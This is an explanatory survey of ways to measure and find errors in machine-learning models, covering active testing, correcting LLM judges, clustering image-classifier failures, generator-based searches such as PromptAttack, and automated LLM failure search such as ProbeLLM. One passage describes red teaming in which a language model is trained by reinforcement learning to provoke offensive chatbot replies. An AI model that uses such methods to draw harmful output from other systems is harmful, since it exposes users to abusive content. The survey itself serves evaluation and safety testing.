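Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs. It fails on 2% of the 9,000 easy inputs and 40% of the 1,000 hard ones, so its overall failure rate is 5.8%. If people label 100 outputs at random, the estimated failure rate has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. If they instead label 72 easy and 28 hard ones, the plain average is far too high, because hard inputs make up 28% of the sample but only 10% of the outputs. Weighting the easy and hard failure rates by 0.9 and 0.1 removes this bias, and the standard error falls to 1.75 points. A random sample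 would need about 179 labels to match this.

The split of 72 to 28 follows Neyman allocation, which gives each group labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its results. In practice, nobody knows these rates beforehand, so testers need a second model, the surrogate, to predict which inputs are hard.

The usual form of active testing gives every input its own probability of being chosen. Suppose that there are $N$ inputs and a budget of $M$ labels, and that the software picked the $m$-th input with probability $q_m$. A random draw from the inputs still unlabelled at that point would have picked it with probability $u_m = 1/(N-m+1)$. The result for that input gets the weight

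$$w_m = 1 + \left(\frac{u_m}{q_m} - 1\right)\frac{N-M}{N-m}$$

If all remaining inputs are equally likely to be picked, every weight is 1. An input that the software was unlikely to pick gets a larger weight, because it represents many similar inputs that nobody labelled. The weights make the estimate correct on average even if the surrogate's predictions are poor, but poor predictions make individual estimates less precise.

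Earlier versions retrained the surrogate after new labels came in, which takes a lot of compute for large models. Berrada and colleagues instead used a language model as the surrogate, gave it a few labelled examples in its prompt, and did not update it afterwards. On four text classification datasets, the median reduction in the estimate's error was 32% compared with random sampling. The surrogate could be ten times smaller than the target model. Older models also worked as surrogates for newer ones, so a team could use last year's model to choose which examples to label when testing this year's.

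Active testing did badly for one combination of models on a sentiment dataset, and Berrada and colleagues traced this to wrong labels. The weights probably made those labels more harmful. The software rarely picks an input when the surrogate is confident of the answer, so it gives that input a large weight when it does pick it, and a wrong label then counts heavily. Human labellers also make mistakes, and because active testing uses fewer labels, there are fewer others to offset each mistake.

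For models that write out their answers, the savings have been smaller. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that adapted versions of the weighting method did no better than random sampling. The surrogate and the target model often found different inputs difficult, and the weights magnified these mismatches. So Liu and colleagues went back to sampling from groups, as in the example of easy and hard inputs:

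1. The surrogate answers each question ten times.
2. The software sorts the questions into five groups by how much the ten answers differ in meaning. One group holds the questions where all ten agree.
3. Larger groups and groups with more disagreement get more labels.
4. People label a random sample from each group, and the software weights the results by group size.

| Test set | Labels needed with random sampling | Labels needed with this method | Saving |
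|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (academic subjects) | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder academic questions) | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench (questions about pictures) | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

The average saving of 22.9% would help a team that pays experts for each answer, but it is much smaller than the tenfold savings that ease.ml/ci gets from comparing similar versions. Dividing the labels among the groups better would hardly increase the saving, because in one detailed comparison the method's error was within about one percentage point of what it would have been with perfect knowledge of the target model's results. All four test sets have answers that software can extract and compare. Liu and colleagues consider open-ended answers an unsolved problem, because disagreement over what counts as correct can hide the gain in precision.

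Active testing concentrates on likely errors, but it is a poor way to discover new ones. If the surrogate and the target model both confidently classify white dogs as cats, the software will seldom select white dogs for people to label. The weights in the estimate account for this, but if people label only a few images, they may never see a white dog.

### Correcting an automatic judge

A language model can judge thousands of outputs for little money, but its mistakes don't average out if it is consistently too lenient or too strict. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare ways of correcting such a judge with a small sample that people have checked. In prediction-powered inference, the software measures the judge's average error on the checked sample and subtracts it from the result for the large one:

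$$\hat{\theta} = \hat{p} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat{Y}_j - Y_j)$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the failure rate according to the judge on the large sample. For output $j$ in the checked sample of $m$ outputs, $\hat{Y}_j$ is the judge's verdict and $Y_j$ is the human verdict, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass.

Suppose the judge marks 12% of 10,000 outputs as failures. The judge and people then both label another 200 outputs, of which the judge marks 22 (11%) as failures and people mark 28 (14%). The judge's failure rate is 3 points too low on these 200 outputs, so the corrected estimate is $12\% - (11\% - 14\%) = 15\%$.

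The precision of this estimate depends on how often the judge and the people disagree about individual outputs, which the percentages alone don't show. The table gives two cases that fit the same percentages, with margins of error calculated from Chen and colleagues' variance formula.

| In the 200 checked outputs | Disagreement on 10 | Disagreement on 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that the judge missed | 8 | 18 |
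| Passes that the judge failed | 2 | 12 |
| Corrected estimate | 15% | 15% |
| 95% margin | ±3.1 points | ±5.4 points |

The 200 human verdicts alone would give an estimate of 14%, with a margin of ±4.8 points. Adding the better judge gives the precision of about 470 human verdicts, while adding the worse one makes the estimate less precise than using the human verdicts alone. A refinement avoids this loss of precision by multiplying the judge's contribution by a factor $\lambda$, which is smaller for a less reliable judge. In the example, the estimate becomes $14\% + \lambda(12\% - 11\%)$, which is 15% as before when $\lambda$ is 1.

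The Rogan–Gladen estimator, an older method from medical statistics, uses the judge's error rate on real failures and its error rate on real passes. With the better judge, it gives an estimate of 15.4%. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has lower variance than this estimator for large samples.

Both methods require a random sample of outputs for people to check. If people only check outputs that the judge marked as failures, they will never see the failures it missed. The correction may also not carry over to the next version of the target model, because the judge could miss more failures when a model writes more persuasively. A careful team would therefore check a new sample for each version.

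Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) combine this kind of correction with active testing in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*. Their method tends to select inputs whose loss is likely to differ most from the value implied by the automatic predictions, so people spend less time confirming predictions that were already accurate. It gave more precise estimates than existing methods on image classification and on predicting numbers from tables. They did not test it on judging free text.

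These corrections don't identify the failures that the judge missed. If 15% of the 10,000 outputs are failures, there are about 1,500 of them. The judge marked 1,200 outputs as failures, and if it is right as often as the better judge was in the checked sample, about 1,090 of those are real. The other 400 or so failures are among the 8,800 outputs that it passed. The only missed failures the team knows about are the eight in the checked sample. If several of these have something in common, a tester can use them as examples to start a new guided search.

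## Finding errors in image classifiers without a person in the search

If no person marks pictures in every round, a search for new errors in an image classifier needs another source of correct answers. Some researchers take pictures that people have already labelled and look for groups that the target model often gets wrong. Others use an image generator and assume that a picture made from the prompt "minivan" shows a minivan.

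### Grouping the errors in labelled pictures

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that groups a classifier's errors and describes each group in words. One example is a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Patients already being treated for a collapsed lung typically have a chest drain, and models have learned to rely on it. These models often miss collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, for whom a missed diagnosis can be fatal. A hospital's data may not record which X-rays show a drain, so developers can't sort the errors by that feature.

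Domino needs labelled pictures and the target model's answers, but no access to the model's internals. It works in three steps:

1. It computes an embedding of each picture with CLIP, or with a similar model trained on X-rays and their written reports.
2. It sorts the pictures into clusters whose members look alike and share the same kind of error.
3. It chooses a phrase to describe each cluster.

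For the second step, Domino uses a mixture model, which assumes that each picture comes from one of several hidden clusters. Every cluster has a typical region of the embedding space, a typical mix of correct labels and a typical mix of answers from the target model. The software adjusts all of these to make the observed data as probable as possible, which means maximising

$$\sum_{i} \log \sum_{j} P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

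$S_j$ stands for membership of cluster $j$, $z_i$ is the embedding of picture $i$, $y_i$ is its correct label and $\hat{y}_i$ is the target model's prediction. The exponent $\gamma$ controls how much the labels and predictions affect the clustering. When $\gamma$ is 0, the software clusters the pictures by appearance alone. When $\gamma$ is high, it may put all bananas mistaken for microwaves into one cluster, even if the pictures have little else in common.

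To find a phrase, Domino averages the embeddings in a cluster and subtracts the average embedding of the cluster's most common class. In a cluster of banana pictures, this removes most of what they share with other banana pictures and might leave something like "kitchen counter". Domino compares the result with the embeddings of thousands of phrases and returns the best match.

Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each contained a known group of inputs on which the model did badly, because the group was rare in the training data, had many wrong labels or didn't fit a misleading correlation. Their method, Domino, found the group in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In the photographs, its top-ranked phrase named the group correctly in 35–41% of cases, depending on the type of error.

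Domino missed almost two thirds of the failing groups, even though the researchers had made sure each test contained one. For photographs that broke a misleading correlation, its clustering did worse than a simple program that sorted the pictures by correct label and model answer. Eyuboglu and colleagues themselves warn that a tool like Domino could give developers a false sense of security.

### How Domino compared with AdaVision

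Gao and colleagues compared the 30 groups people had found using AdaVision with 30 from Domino, which clustered pictures of the same six categories from ImageNet's validation set. They tried two variants of Domino, one that described the clusters by filling in templates with the language model BERT and one that used the captioning model OFA. They measured failure rates on new pictures, as they did for AdaVision's groups.

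On ViT-H/14, Domino's groups had average failure rates of 8.6% with BERT and 7.33% with OFA, compared with 28.47% for AdaVision's groups. These averages leave out descriptions that made no sense or did not refer to the object, which made up 61.6% of the BERT variant's descriptions and 33.3% of the OFA variant's. One was "a photo of setup by banana", and another, for a cluster of lemons, mentioned three oranges and an apple.

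A sensible description can also mislead. Domino described one cluster of errors as a woman sitting on a chair and holding a broom, but ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of new pictures that matched this description. It was accurate but probably left out whatever had caused the errors.

AdaVision's developers ran the comparison, chose the categories and judged the new pictures. ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per category, and ViT-H/14 fails on 11.47% of them in these six categories, or about six pictures in each. Domino had to find five groups from so few errors, while AdaVision's testers could search billions of pictures for 20 minutes. The result mainly shows that clustering works poorly when a good model has made few errors on a small dataset. But Domino didn't do well on ResNet-50 either, even though that model makes twice as many errors. Domino's groups had failure rates of 20.44% and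 25.45%, compared with 56.93% for AdaVision's.

Domino's usable descriptions, however, led to pictures on which ViT-H/14 failed about six times as often as on pictures found with plain descriptions such as "a photo of a banana".

### Letting people describe the clusters

If automatic descriptions are the weak point, people could describe the clusters instead. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how well this works. They trained ResNet-18, a small image model, to recognise objects in everyday photographs, and chose five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Domino and PlaneSpot, another clustering method, each produced 20 groups. For comparison, the researchers made 20 random selections of misclassified pictures.

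Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 of these 60 sets without knowing which method had produced them. They saw 20 pictures from each set and wrote down what kind of picture the model seemed to fail on. The researchers then looked for up to 40 pictures that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those pictures was at least 20 percentage points lower than on typical pictures of the object. For 44 of the 180 descriptions, they couldn't find enough matching pictures to decide.

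| | Domino | PlaneSpot | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions | 73% | 49% | 35% |
| Pictures that fitted the student's description, out of 20 | 12.9 | 12.8 | 8.8 |

For correctness, only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. Domino did much better here than in the comparison with AdaVision, probably because people wrote the descriptions, the target model was weaker, and the researchers had set aside 75% of a large dataset for testing, which gave Domino many more errors to cluster.

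Still, about a quarter of the descriptions based on Domino's groups were wrong, and the students had no way of telling which. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures in a cluster were no more likely to be correct (60%) than descriptions overall (61%).

Johnson and colleagues suspect this happens because clustering methods select for failures. For example, a cluster could contain 15 misclassified pictures of trains in snow even though the model recognises hundreds of other trains in snow. Anyone who saw the cluster would name snow as the problem, and the company might then spend money collecting snowy pictures that the model doesn't need.

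The students also disagreed with each other. Three of them saw each cluster. All three gave the same description for only 25% of the clusters, such as one of broccoli on pizza, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%. Several students said they wanted to see more pictures, and one wanted to search for pictures to check a description, as AdaVision's testers can.

### Choosing the descriptions first

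People can avoid having to interpret clusters by deciding beforehand which features matter. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models Along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) start with dimensions that safety experts might specify, such as weather, time of day and road type in a test of a car's camera. A general-purpose image model tags each picture with a value for each dimension, and a search algorithm looks for combinations of values on which the target model does badly.

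Every group then has a description from the start. Each group also includes all the pictures with the same tags, whether the target model got them right or wrong, so a few selected failures can't make the whole group look bad.

The tags are sometimes wrong, however, which matters most for rare groups. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 pictures show snow, and that the target model fails on 80% of these and 5% of the rest. If the tags are right 95% of the time, the software correctly tags 95 pictures as "snow" and mistakenly tags another 495. The measured failure rate for "snow" is only 17%, because most of the tagged pictures show no snow. Gannamaneni and colleagues include a method for handling incorrect tags. They report that their algorithm recovered weaknesses in synthetic and real datasets, and identified others in several publicly available vision models.

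Other recent methods still cluster the pictures but aim to describe the clusters better. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) subtracts the class average from each picture's embedding before clustering, whereas Domino does so only when it chooses a phrase. The clusters should then depend more on the surroundings than on the object. A vision-language model, which processes both pictures and text, describes a collage from each cluster in five words. For medical pictures, *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) adds information from written reports and patient data, which may include features that are hard to see.

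*CB-SLICE* (2026) makes the more basic objection that CLIP and similar models have no connection to how the target model makes its decisions. A description based on CLIP may name something visible in the pictures but irrelevant to the errors, as may have happened with the woman on the chair. *CB-SLICE* presents a method for concept bottleneck models, which first recognise readable concepts in a picture and then base their answer on them. The method's descriptions use those concepts, so they relate directly to the model's decisions. However, most image classifiers aren't built this way.

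When a model has to find individual objects, a description of the whole picture may be too vague. For example, "a street in winter" doesn't specify whether there is snow on the stop sign. *GH-ESD* (2025) therefore uses descriptions of smaller regions, from which a language model helps propose failure patterns. A vision-language model then checks which regions match each pattern, and a statistical test shows whether errors are more common in those regions.

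None of these methods can find an error on a kind of picture that the dataset lacks. *FailureAtlas* (2025) makes this criticism of earlier work and presents a tool for testing image generators. The problem is easier to avoid with generators because software can write any prompt. Testing a classifier in a similar way also requires a generator to turn the prompts into pictures.

### Generating more pictures from captions of failures

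Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, built a search from two existing models, the image generator Imagen and the captioning model Flamingo. It works like this:

1. Imagen makes many pictures of a category from a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)".
2. The target model classifies them, and the software keeps the mistakes, leaving out confusions between closely related categories.
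3. Flamingo writes captions for the misclassified pictures, which the software can first sort into clusters.
4. Imagen makes new pictures from each caption. If the target model fails on more of them than on the plain pictures, the caption describes a possible systematic error.
5. The software tries shorter versions of the caption to find out which part of it matters.

Step 4 tests each description on new pictures, which the students in Johnson and colleagues' study couldn't do. But the new pictures come from the same generator, so Wiles and colleagues also had to check their results on real photographs.

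They tested a ResNet-50 on three categories and chose one wrong answer to investigate for each. The table shows how often the model gave each wrong answer before and after the software added the sentence it had found.

| Category | Wrong answer | Plain prompt | Added sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | Snow leopard | 0.00022% | "the background is green" | 0.0032% |
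| Fly | Bee | 0.0014% | "it is on a flower" | 0.72% |
| Crayfish | Chain-link fence | 0.00047% | "it is in a net" | 1.73% |

For crayfish, the error became about 3,700 times as common, but it still affected fewer than one picture in 50. The rate of wrong answers of any kind rose from 0.93% to 6.31% for crayfish and from 0.48% to 4.11% for flies. Some of the rates were so low that the researchers needed a huge number of pictures to measure them, including 9.1 million plain pictures of Persian cats to get 20 that the model labelled as snow leopards.

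The model showed the same tendency on real photographs. It labelled none of 30 pictures of flies from Google's image search as bees, but mislabelled two of 30 flies on flowers that way. It labelled four of 30 crayfish in nets as a chain-link fence, but no ordinary crayfish.

The generated pictures were much easier for the model to classify than real ones. It failed on 16% of Persian cats, 8% of flies and 18% of crayfish in ImageNet, but on less than 1% of the plain generated pictures in each category. Wiles and colleagues suggest that the generator tends to draw typical examples. If so, it will rarely produce the unusual pictures that a search for errors needs most. It also made about 9% of its crayfish blue, although only around one in 10,000 real crayfish are that colour.

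The search missed an error that a person could easily have guessed. When the researchers added "it is walking in the snow" to the prompt for Persian cats, the model's overall failure rate rose to 8.15%, compared with 0.64% for the automatically suggested green background. Cats in snow were apparently too rare among the plain pictures for the software to find them. Captions can also leave out the cause of an error. The model labelled one picture of a crayfish as a chain-link fence for a reason that was obvious to a person, but the caption mentioned only details such as the crayfish's colour and antennae.

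The generated failures may still be useful for testing later models. In a separate experiment, the researchers collected 12,332 generated pictures that one ResNet-50 misclassified. A second ResNet-50, trained from different random starting values, also misclassified 78% of them. Models first trained on a larger dataset misclassified between 39% and 53%.

### Testing conditions from a list

PromptAttack, the method from Metzen and colleagues, prompts the generator directly for unusual conditions. Domain experts first list the dimensions of the operational design domain (the conditions under which the classifier is supposed to work) and the possible values of each. A template turns each combination of values into a prompt for Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator. The classifier then labels the generated images, and the software ranks the combinations by how badly the classifier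 does on them.

Some pictures are difficult for any classifier. In thick fog, even a perfect observer may be unable to tell a minivan from another van, so the target model's errors there don't show a weakness that developers could fix. Metzen and colleagues therefore define the excess risk of a group $z$ as

$$R(z) = R_f(z) - R_B(z)$$

The first term is the target model's average loss on pictures from the group. Loss measures how wrong an answer is. In the simplest case, it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the failure rate. The second term is the unavoidable risk, the average loss of a classifier that knew the true probability of each label. If the target model fails on 35% of foggy pictures and an ideal classifier fails on 30%, the excess risk is five percentage points. A 25% failure rate on clear pictures would be a bigger problem if an ideal classifier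 rarely failed on them.

Nobody can calculate either term exactly, so PromptAttack relies on several approximations:

- It estimates the target model's risk from a small sample, usually 16 pictures per group.
- It uses generated pictures, because real ones are hard to get for rare groups and seldom have the necessary tags.
- It names the category in the prompt and treats that category as the correct label.
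- It assumes that the unavoidable risk is practically zero. This is reasonable only if the experts choose conditions in which the categories remain clearly different.

The generator sometimes draws something other than what the prompt asks for, and the target model is then wrongly counted as failing. To limit the effect of such pictures, the software uses the median loss. Suppose five of 16 pictures show no minivan, and the target model's confidence in "minivan" is 0 for these and 0.95 for the rest. If the loss is one minus the confidence, the average loss is 0.35, but the median is only 0.05. However, the median would be just as low if all 16 pictures showed minivans and the model had missed five of them.

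### Covering many combinations with few tests

The number of combinations grows quickly with each new dimension. Metzen and colleagues tested all 100 combinations in a small domain of cars with five colours, five backgrounds and four types. Larger domains require a selection, which PromptAttack can make with combinatorial testing, a technique from software engineering that covers every combination of a few dimensions at least once.

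This table covers every pair of values in the car domain with only 25 tests. Each cell is one test and gives the type of car.

| | Forest | Desert | City | Mountain | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Van | SUV | Sedan | Cabriolet | Any |
| White | SUV | Sedan | Cabriolet | Any | Van |
| Red | Sedan | Cabriolet | Any | Van | SUV |
| Green | Cabriolet | Any | Van | SUV | Sedan |
| Blue | Any | Van | SUV | Sedan | Cabriolet |

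Every colour appears with every background, because the table has a cell for each pair. Every type appears at least once in each row and column, so it occurs with every colour and every background. Covering all these combinations takes at least 25 tests, because there are 25 pairs of colour and background.

If the target model fails on all red cars at the beach, one of these tests will cover that failure. The only red car at the beach in the tests is an SUV, so they will miss a failure limited to red cabriolets at the beach. Finding every error that depends on three values would require testing all 100 combinations in this domain.

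Naming the conditions in the prompt greatly changes what the generator draws. The researchers generated 40,000 pictures from the prompt "An image of a car", and at least one of the 100 combinations made up fewer than one in 10,000 of them. When they requested each combination equally often, each made up at least 0.5% of the pictures, compared with 1% in a perfectly even spread. CLIP classified about 89% of the pictures as showing the combination named in the prompt.

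### Finding planted errors

Because nobody knows all the errors of a real classifier, Metzen and colleagues built one with planted errors. It used CLIP to decide whether a picture was closer to the text "an image of a car" or "an image of a truck". To make the classifier fail on red sedans in forests, for example, they added three texts, describing a red car, a car in a forest and a sedan. The classifier compared each picture with all three and kept the lowest similarity, so only a picture that matched all of them got a high score. It then counted this score as evidence for "truck".

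The researchers planted 20 errors, one at a time, and had PromptAttack rank the 100 combinations. With at least 16 pictures per combination, the one with the planted error usually ranked at or near the top. Five rendering steps were enough for the search to work well, even though picture quality was noticeably worse.

The choice of generator mattered much more. Stable Diffusion 1.5 gave far better results than two newer versions because it followed the prompts more faithfully. A team that switches to a newer generator between rounds of testing could therefore get different results even if the target model hasn't changed.

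Finding the planted errors in this benchmark is easier than finding unknown ones. The planted combination was always on the list, and the researchers had defined it in nearly the same words as the prompts. The good result shows that PromptAttack can find errors its list covers, but the benchmark doesn't measure how many of a real model's errors such a list would cover.

### Minivans that look like snowplows

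For a more realistic test, Metzen and colleagues searched five ImageNet classifiers for conditions in which they confuse minivans with other vehicles. The domain had four viewpoints, four sizes, 13 colours, six kinds of weather and 15 backgrounds, which make 18,720 combinations. Most dimensions included a neutral value that left the feature unspecified. The software covered every combination of values for any three dimensions with 1,230 tests. This is close to the minimum, because colour, background and weather have 1,170 combinations. At 16 pictures per test, the search needed 19,680 pictures, whereas testing the entire domain would have taken almost 300,000.

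One of the strongest results involved pictures of a small orange minivan seen from behind, in front of a snowy forest. ViT-B/16, a smaller relative of the classifier in AdaVision's study, labelled 300 of 1,000 such pictures as snowplows. Changing only one feature of an ordinary minivan picture, such as its colour, did not mislead the model, so a tester who tried one change at a time would not have found this error. The researchers attribute the error to the fact that snowplows are more often orange and more often in snowy places than minivans are, and that a rear view doesn't show that the plough is missing.

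VGG16, an older model, labelled 25% of these minivans as snowplows, while the more modern ConvNeXt-B labelled only 1% that way. ConvNeXt-B recognised nearly all of the minivans, which suggests that most of the pictures did show minivans.

The difference almost disappeared on real photographs. The researchers found 16 matching pictures in LAION-5B. VGG16 labelled eight of them as snowplows, and ConvNeXt-B labelled six. The sample is small, and the pictures may be unusually difficult because they were the closest matches to the description. But six out of 16 would be very unlikely if the true rate were 1%. The error found with generated pictures is therefore real, but ConvNeXt-B makes it much more often than its results on those pictures suggested.

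In a second experiment, the researchers looked for groups of people whom two classifiers might mistake for apes, an offensive error that Google's photo service had made in 2015. They tested 1,371 of 12,150 combinations of age, gender, region, hair and background, and considered only each model's scores for "human" and "ape". For old African men with long hair, one model scored "ape" higher than "human" in up to 25% of the pictures, although it classified most other groups correctly.

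### What the experts still have to do

PromptAttack searches without people but still needs them to set it up. Someone who knows how the classifier will be used has to choose the dimensions and values and make sure that the categories don't overlap under those conditions. Someone also has to write the prompt template and check that it works. The researchers gave the word "minivan" extra weight so that the generator would draw one reliably. They also found that prompts for "lightning" in front of a house usually produced good lighting instead. The software can't reliably identify supposed errors caused by the generator without a person to look at the pictures.

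Most of this work can be reused for the next model version. PromptAttack chooses its combinations before collecting any of the target model's answers, so a team can run the same pictures through every new version, or generate new ones from the same prompts if developers have trained on the old ones. Repeated testing therefore takes little human time. But because the combinations are chosen in advance, PromptAttack's search, unlike AdaVision's, doesn't concentrate on conditions that have already caused failures.

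Adding a dimension increases the number of combinations much more than the number of tests needed. If the experts added four times of day to the minivan domain, the number of combinations would rise from 18,720 to 74,880, but the minimum number of tests needed to cover every combination of values for any three dimensions would still be 1,170. However, the tests would then include an even smaller share of the full combinations. In the original experiment, they included about one in 15, so an error that depends on four or five particular values could easily go unnoticed.

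The software will miss some errors no matter how many combinations it tests. Some arrangements of objects are hard to describe, and the generator may fail to draw some groups of people properly. Most importantly, a fixed list can't reveal a condition that nobody put on it. AdaVision's testers discovered that a kitchen counter could make ViT-H/14 wrongly predict a microwave, but the 15 backgrounds in the minivan experiment did not include a kitchen. A listed value may also be too broad. If the weather is set to "snowy", the generator might draw hundreds of clean stop signs beside snowy roads. A detector could recognise all of them and still miss signs with snow on them.

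## Letting a model run the adaptive search

PromptAttack needs no person because it gives up the adaptive loop. The alternative is to keep the loop and have another model do the person's part. Perez, Huang and colleagues did this for chatbots in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), published the same year as AdaTest. They had one language model write questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters and used a classifier to detect offensive replies, finding tens of thousands. They also trained the question writer by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that provoked offensive replies. A larger share of its questions then did so, but the questions became more alike. Later systems look for ordinary mistakes in a similar way, and much of their design is meant to keep the tests varied.

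### Dividing a budget between new areas and known weak spots

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests language models on questions with definite answers. A second language model and search software do everything a person does in AdaTest, from choosing a group to naming it. In the main experiments, the second model was OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

ProbeLLM starts with questions from an existing benchmark, such as MMLU (academic subjects) or MBPP (short programming tasks), and runs them until the target model has got a set number wrong. These failures are the starting points for two kinds of search:

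- Macro search looks for new areas. The software clusters the questions so far by their embeddings, shows the generator the most central question from each cluster, and asks for one on a different topic.
- Micro search stays near a known weak spot. The generator writes a variation of an earlier question, for example with other names or properties.

Each search stores its tests in a tree. A node is one question with its verdict, and its children are the questions that the generator wrote from it. For each node $v$, the software counts the new questions that have come from that branch, $N(v)$, and how many of them the target model failed, $E(v)$. To choose among the children of a node $u$, it takes the one with the highest value of

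$$\text{UCB}(v \mid u) = \frac{E(v)}{N(v)} + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(v)}}$$

The first term is the branch's failure rate. The second is a bonus that grows while the search visits other branches, and $\beta$ sets how much the bonus counts. The software replaces a count of zero with 1 where the zero would cause an error. Lakkaraju and colleagues used the same kind of trade-off in 2016 to choose between partitions of a fixed pool. ProbeLLM applies the formula first to choose between Macro and Micro, then again at each level of the chosen tree until it reaches a node with room for another child.

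Suppose the search has produced 20 questions. Fifteen came from Micro search, and the target model failed nine of them. Five came from Macro search, and the model failed two. With $\beta = 0.5$, Micro scores 0.82 and Macro 0.79, so the software keeps probing the known weak spot. With $\beta = 1$, the scores are 1.05 and 1.17, so the software tries a new area for the next question.

Huang and colleagues gave the search 100 new questions for each of five benchmarks, or 500 per target model. Between 27% and 82% of the questions went to Macro search, depending on the model and the benchmark.

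The generator must also supply the correct answers. It can run Python code or search the web to work out and check an answer, and the software discards a question if the generator's code still fails after three retries. GPT-5.2 then compares the target model's answer with this reference answer. The comparison is fairly easy, but a wrong reference answer may well go unnoticed when the same model writes the questions and judges the results. Five people later checked a sample and judged 93.6% of its reference answers correct. Requiring a definite answer excludes requests for advice or summaries, which Huang and colleagues leave for future work.

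### From single failures to named groups

After the search, ProbeLLM sorts the failures into groups:

1. GPT-5.2 describes how each wrong answer differs from the reference answer.
2. An embedding model turns the question and this description into a single embedding. Two failures then lie close together if the target model went wrong in similar ways, and not merely because the questions share a subject.
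3. A clustering algorithm finds the dense regions and leaves isolated failures out.
4. For each larger cluster, a language model receives a few central failures and some from the edge. Each failure from the edge comes with the most similar question that the target model answered correctly. The language model then writes a description of the group.

Johnson and colleagues suspected that in image clustering, a cluster of failures can suggest the wrong cause. The correct answers in step 4 address this problem, because a similar question that the target model got right can rule out a wrong cause.

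One of the resulting groups concerns database design. The target model created a separate table of authors, as good practice requires, but also kept an author column in the table of books. Anyone correcting an author's name would then have to change it in both tables. This description would help a developer much more than the label "databases".

The raters in the study scored the descriptions between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5. But they compared each description with failures from its own cluster, so the ratings can't show whether the target model also fails on new questions of the same kind.

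### What ProbeLLM found

The table compares failures on the original benchmark questions with failures that ProbeLLM found.

| Target model | Groups from benchmark failures | Average size | Groups from ProbeLLM | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 30 | 10 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 114 | 11 | 14 |
| Ministral 14B | 6 | 25 | 18 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 60 | 19 | 13 |

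For Llama, both sets of groups contain about 240 failures, but ProbeLLM's are spread over almost five times as many groups. Huang and colleagues also clustered a mix of equal numbers of failures from both sources. Few clusters contained both kinds, which they take as evidence that ProbeLLM finds errors the benchmarks miss. This is probably partly true, because Macro search moves away from topics it has already covered. However, questions written by GPT-5.2 may also share a style that separates them from the benchmark questions, whatever the errors are.

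ProbeLLM also did better than AutoDetect, a 2024 system in which a language model identifies weak topics and writes harder questions about them. Llama 3.1 8B failed 38–67% of AutoDetect's questions, depending on the benchmark, and 71–90% of ProbeLLM's. About 61% of the failures AutoDetect found did not fit into any cluster, compared with 37% of ProbeLLM's. A second method, PAIR, produced failure rates of 35–46%, but its developers built it for a different purpose. Huang and colleagues ran their own versions of both methods for at most three rounds of refinement and present the results only as a point of reference.

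It is unclear how much of ProbeLLM's advantage comes from the selection rule. On four of the five benchmarks, the target models failed more often on questions deeper in the tree, as one would expect if earlier results were helping the search find failures. But the failure rate had no consistent relationship with the balance between Macro and Micro, and no experiment compares the rule with choosing nodes at random.

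A high failure rate can also result from faulty reference answers. GPT-5.2 failed 32% of the questions written by Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 46% of those written by Llama 3.3 70B, a weaker model. The weaker model seems unlikely to have written much harder questions, so some of the difference may come from wrong reference answers, which cause GPT-5.2's correct answers to be counted as failures.

In a comparison of OpenAI's models, the failure rate fell from 75% for GPT-3.5 to 29% for GPT-5.2, and the number of groups of failures fell from 16 to five. One of the remaining groups concerned hyperfine splitting in a type of spectroscopy. Few human testers would have thought of looking there, which is an advantage of letting a model trained on a wide range of text choose the topics. But ProbeLLM doesn't judge whether a product's users would ever ask about spectroscopy.

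### Training a model to ask hard questions

ProbeLLM's generator stays the same throughout the search, and the tree stores the results. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead train the generator in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*. Their "questioner" is a small vision-language model that receives a photograph and writes two questions about it, which the target model answers. A larger vision-language model, the verifier, judges whether each question is valid and whether the answer is right. A valid question is grammatical, stands on its own, can't be answered without the photograph and has one clear answer. The verifier has no reference answer, so it has to determine the correct one from the photograph.

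The questioner's reward is

$$R = \lambda_1\,(\delta_{\text{new}} + \delta_{\text{type}})\,V\,(1 - C) - \lambda_2\,(1 - V)$$

where $V$ is 1 for a valid question and 0 otherwise, $C$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are fixed weights. An invalid question costs the questioner $\lambda_2$. Only a valid question that the target model gets wrong can earn a positive reward, and two measures of variety determine how much:

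- $\delta_{\text{new}}$ is one minus the question's similarity to the closest earlier failure on the same picture.
- $\delta_{\text{type}}$ is $1/(1+m)$, where $m$ is the number of stored questions, across all pictures, that start with the same two words. The first question starting with "How many" gets 1, and the tenth gets 0.1.

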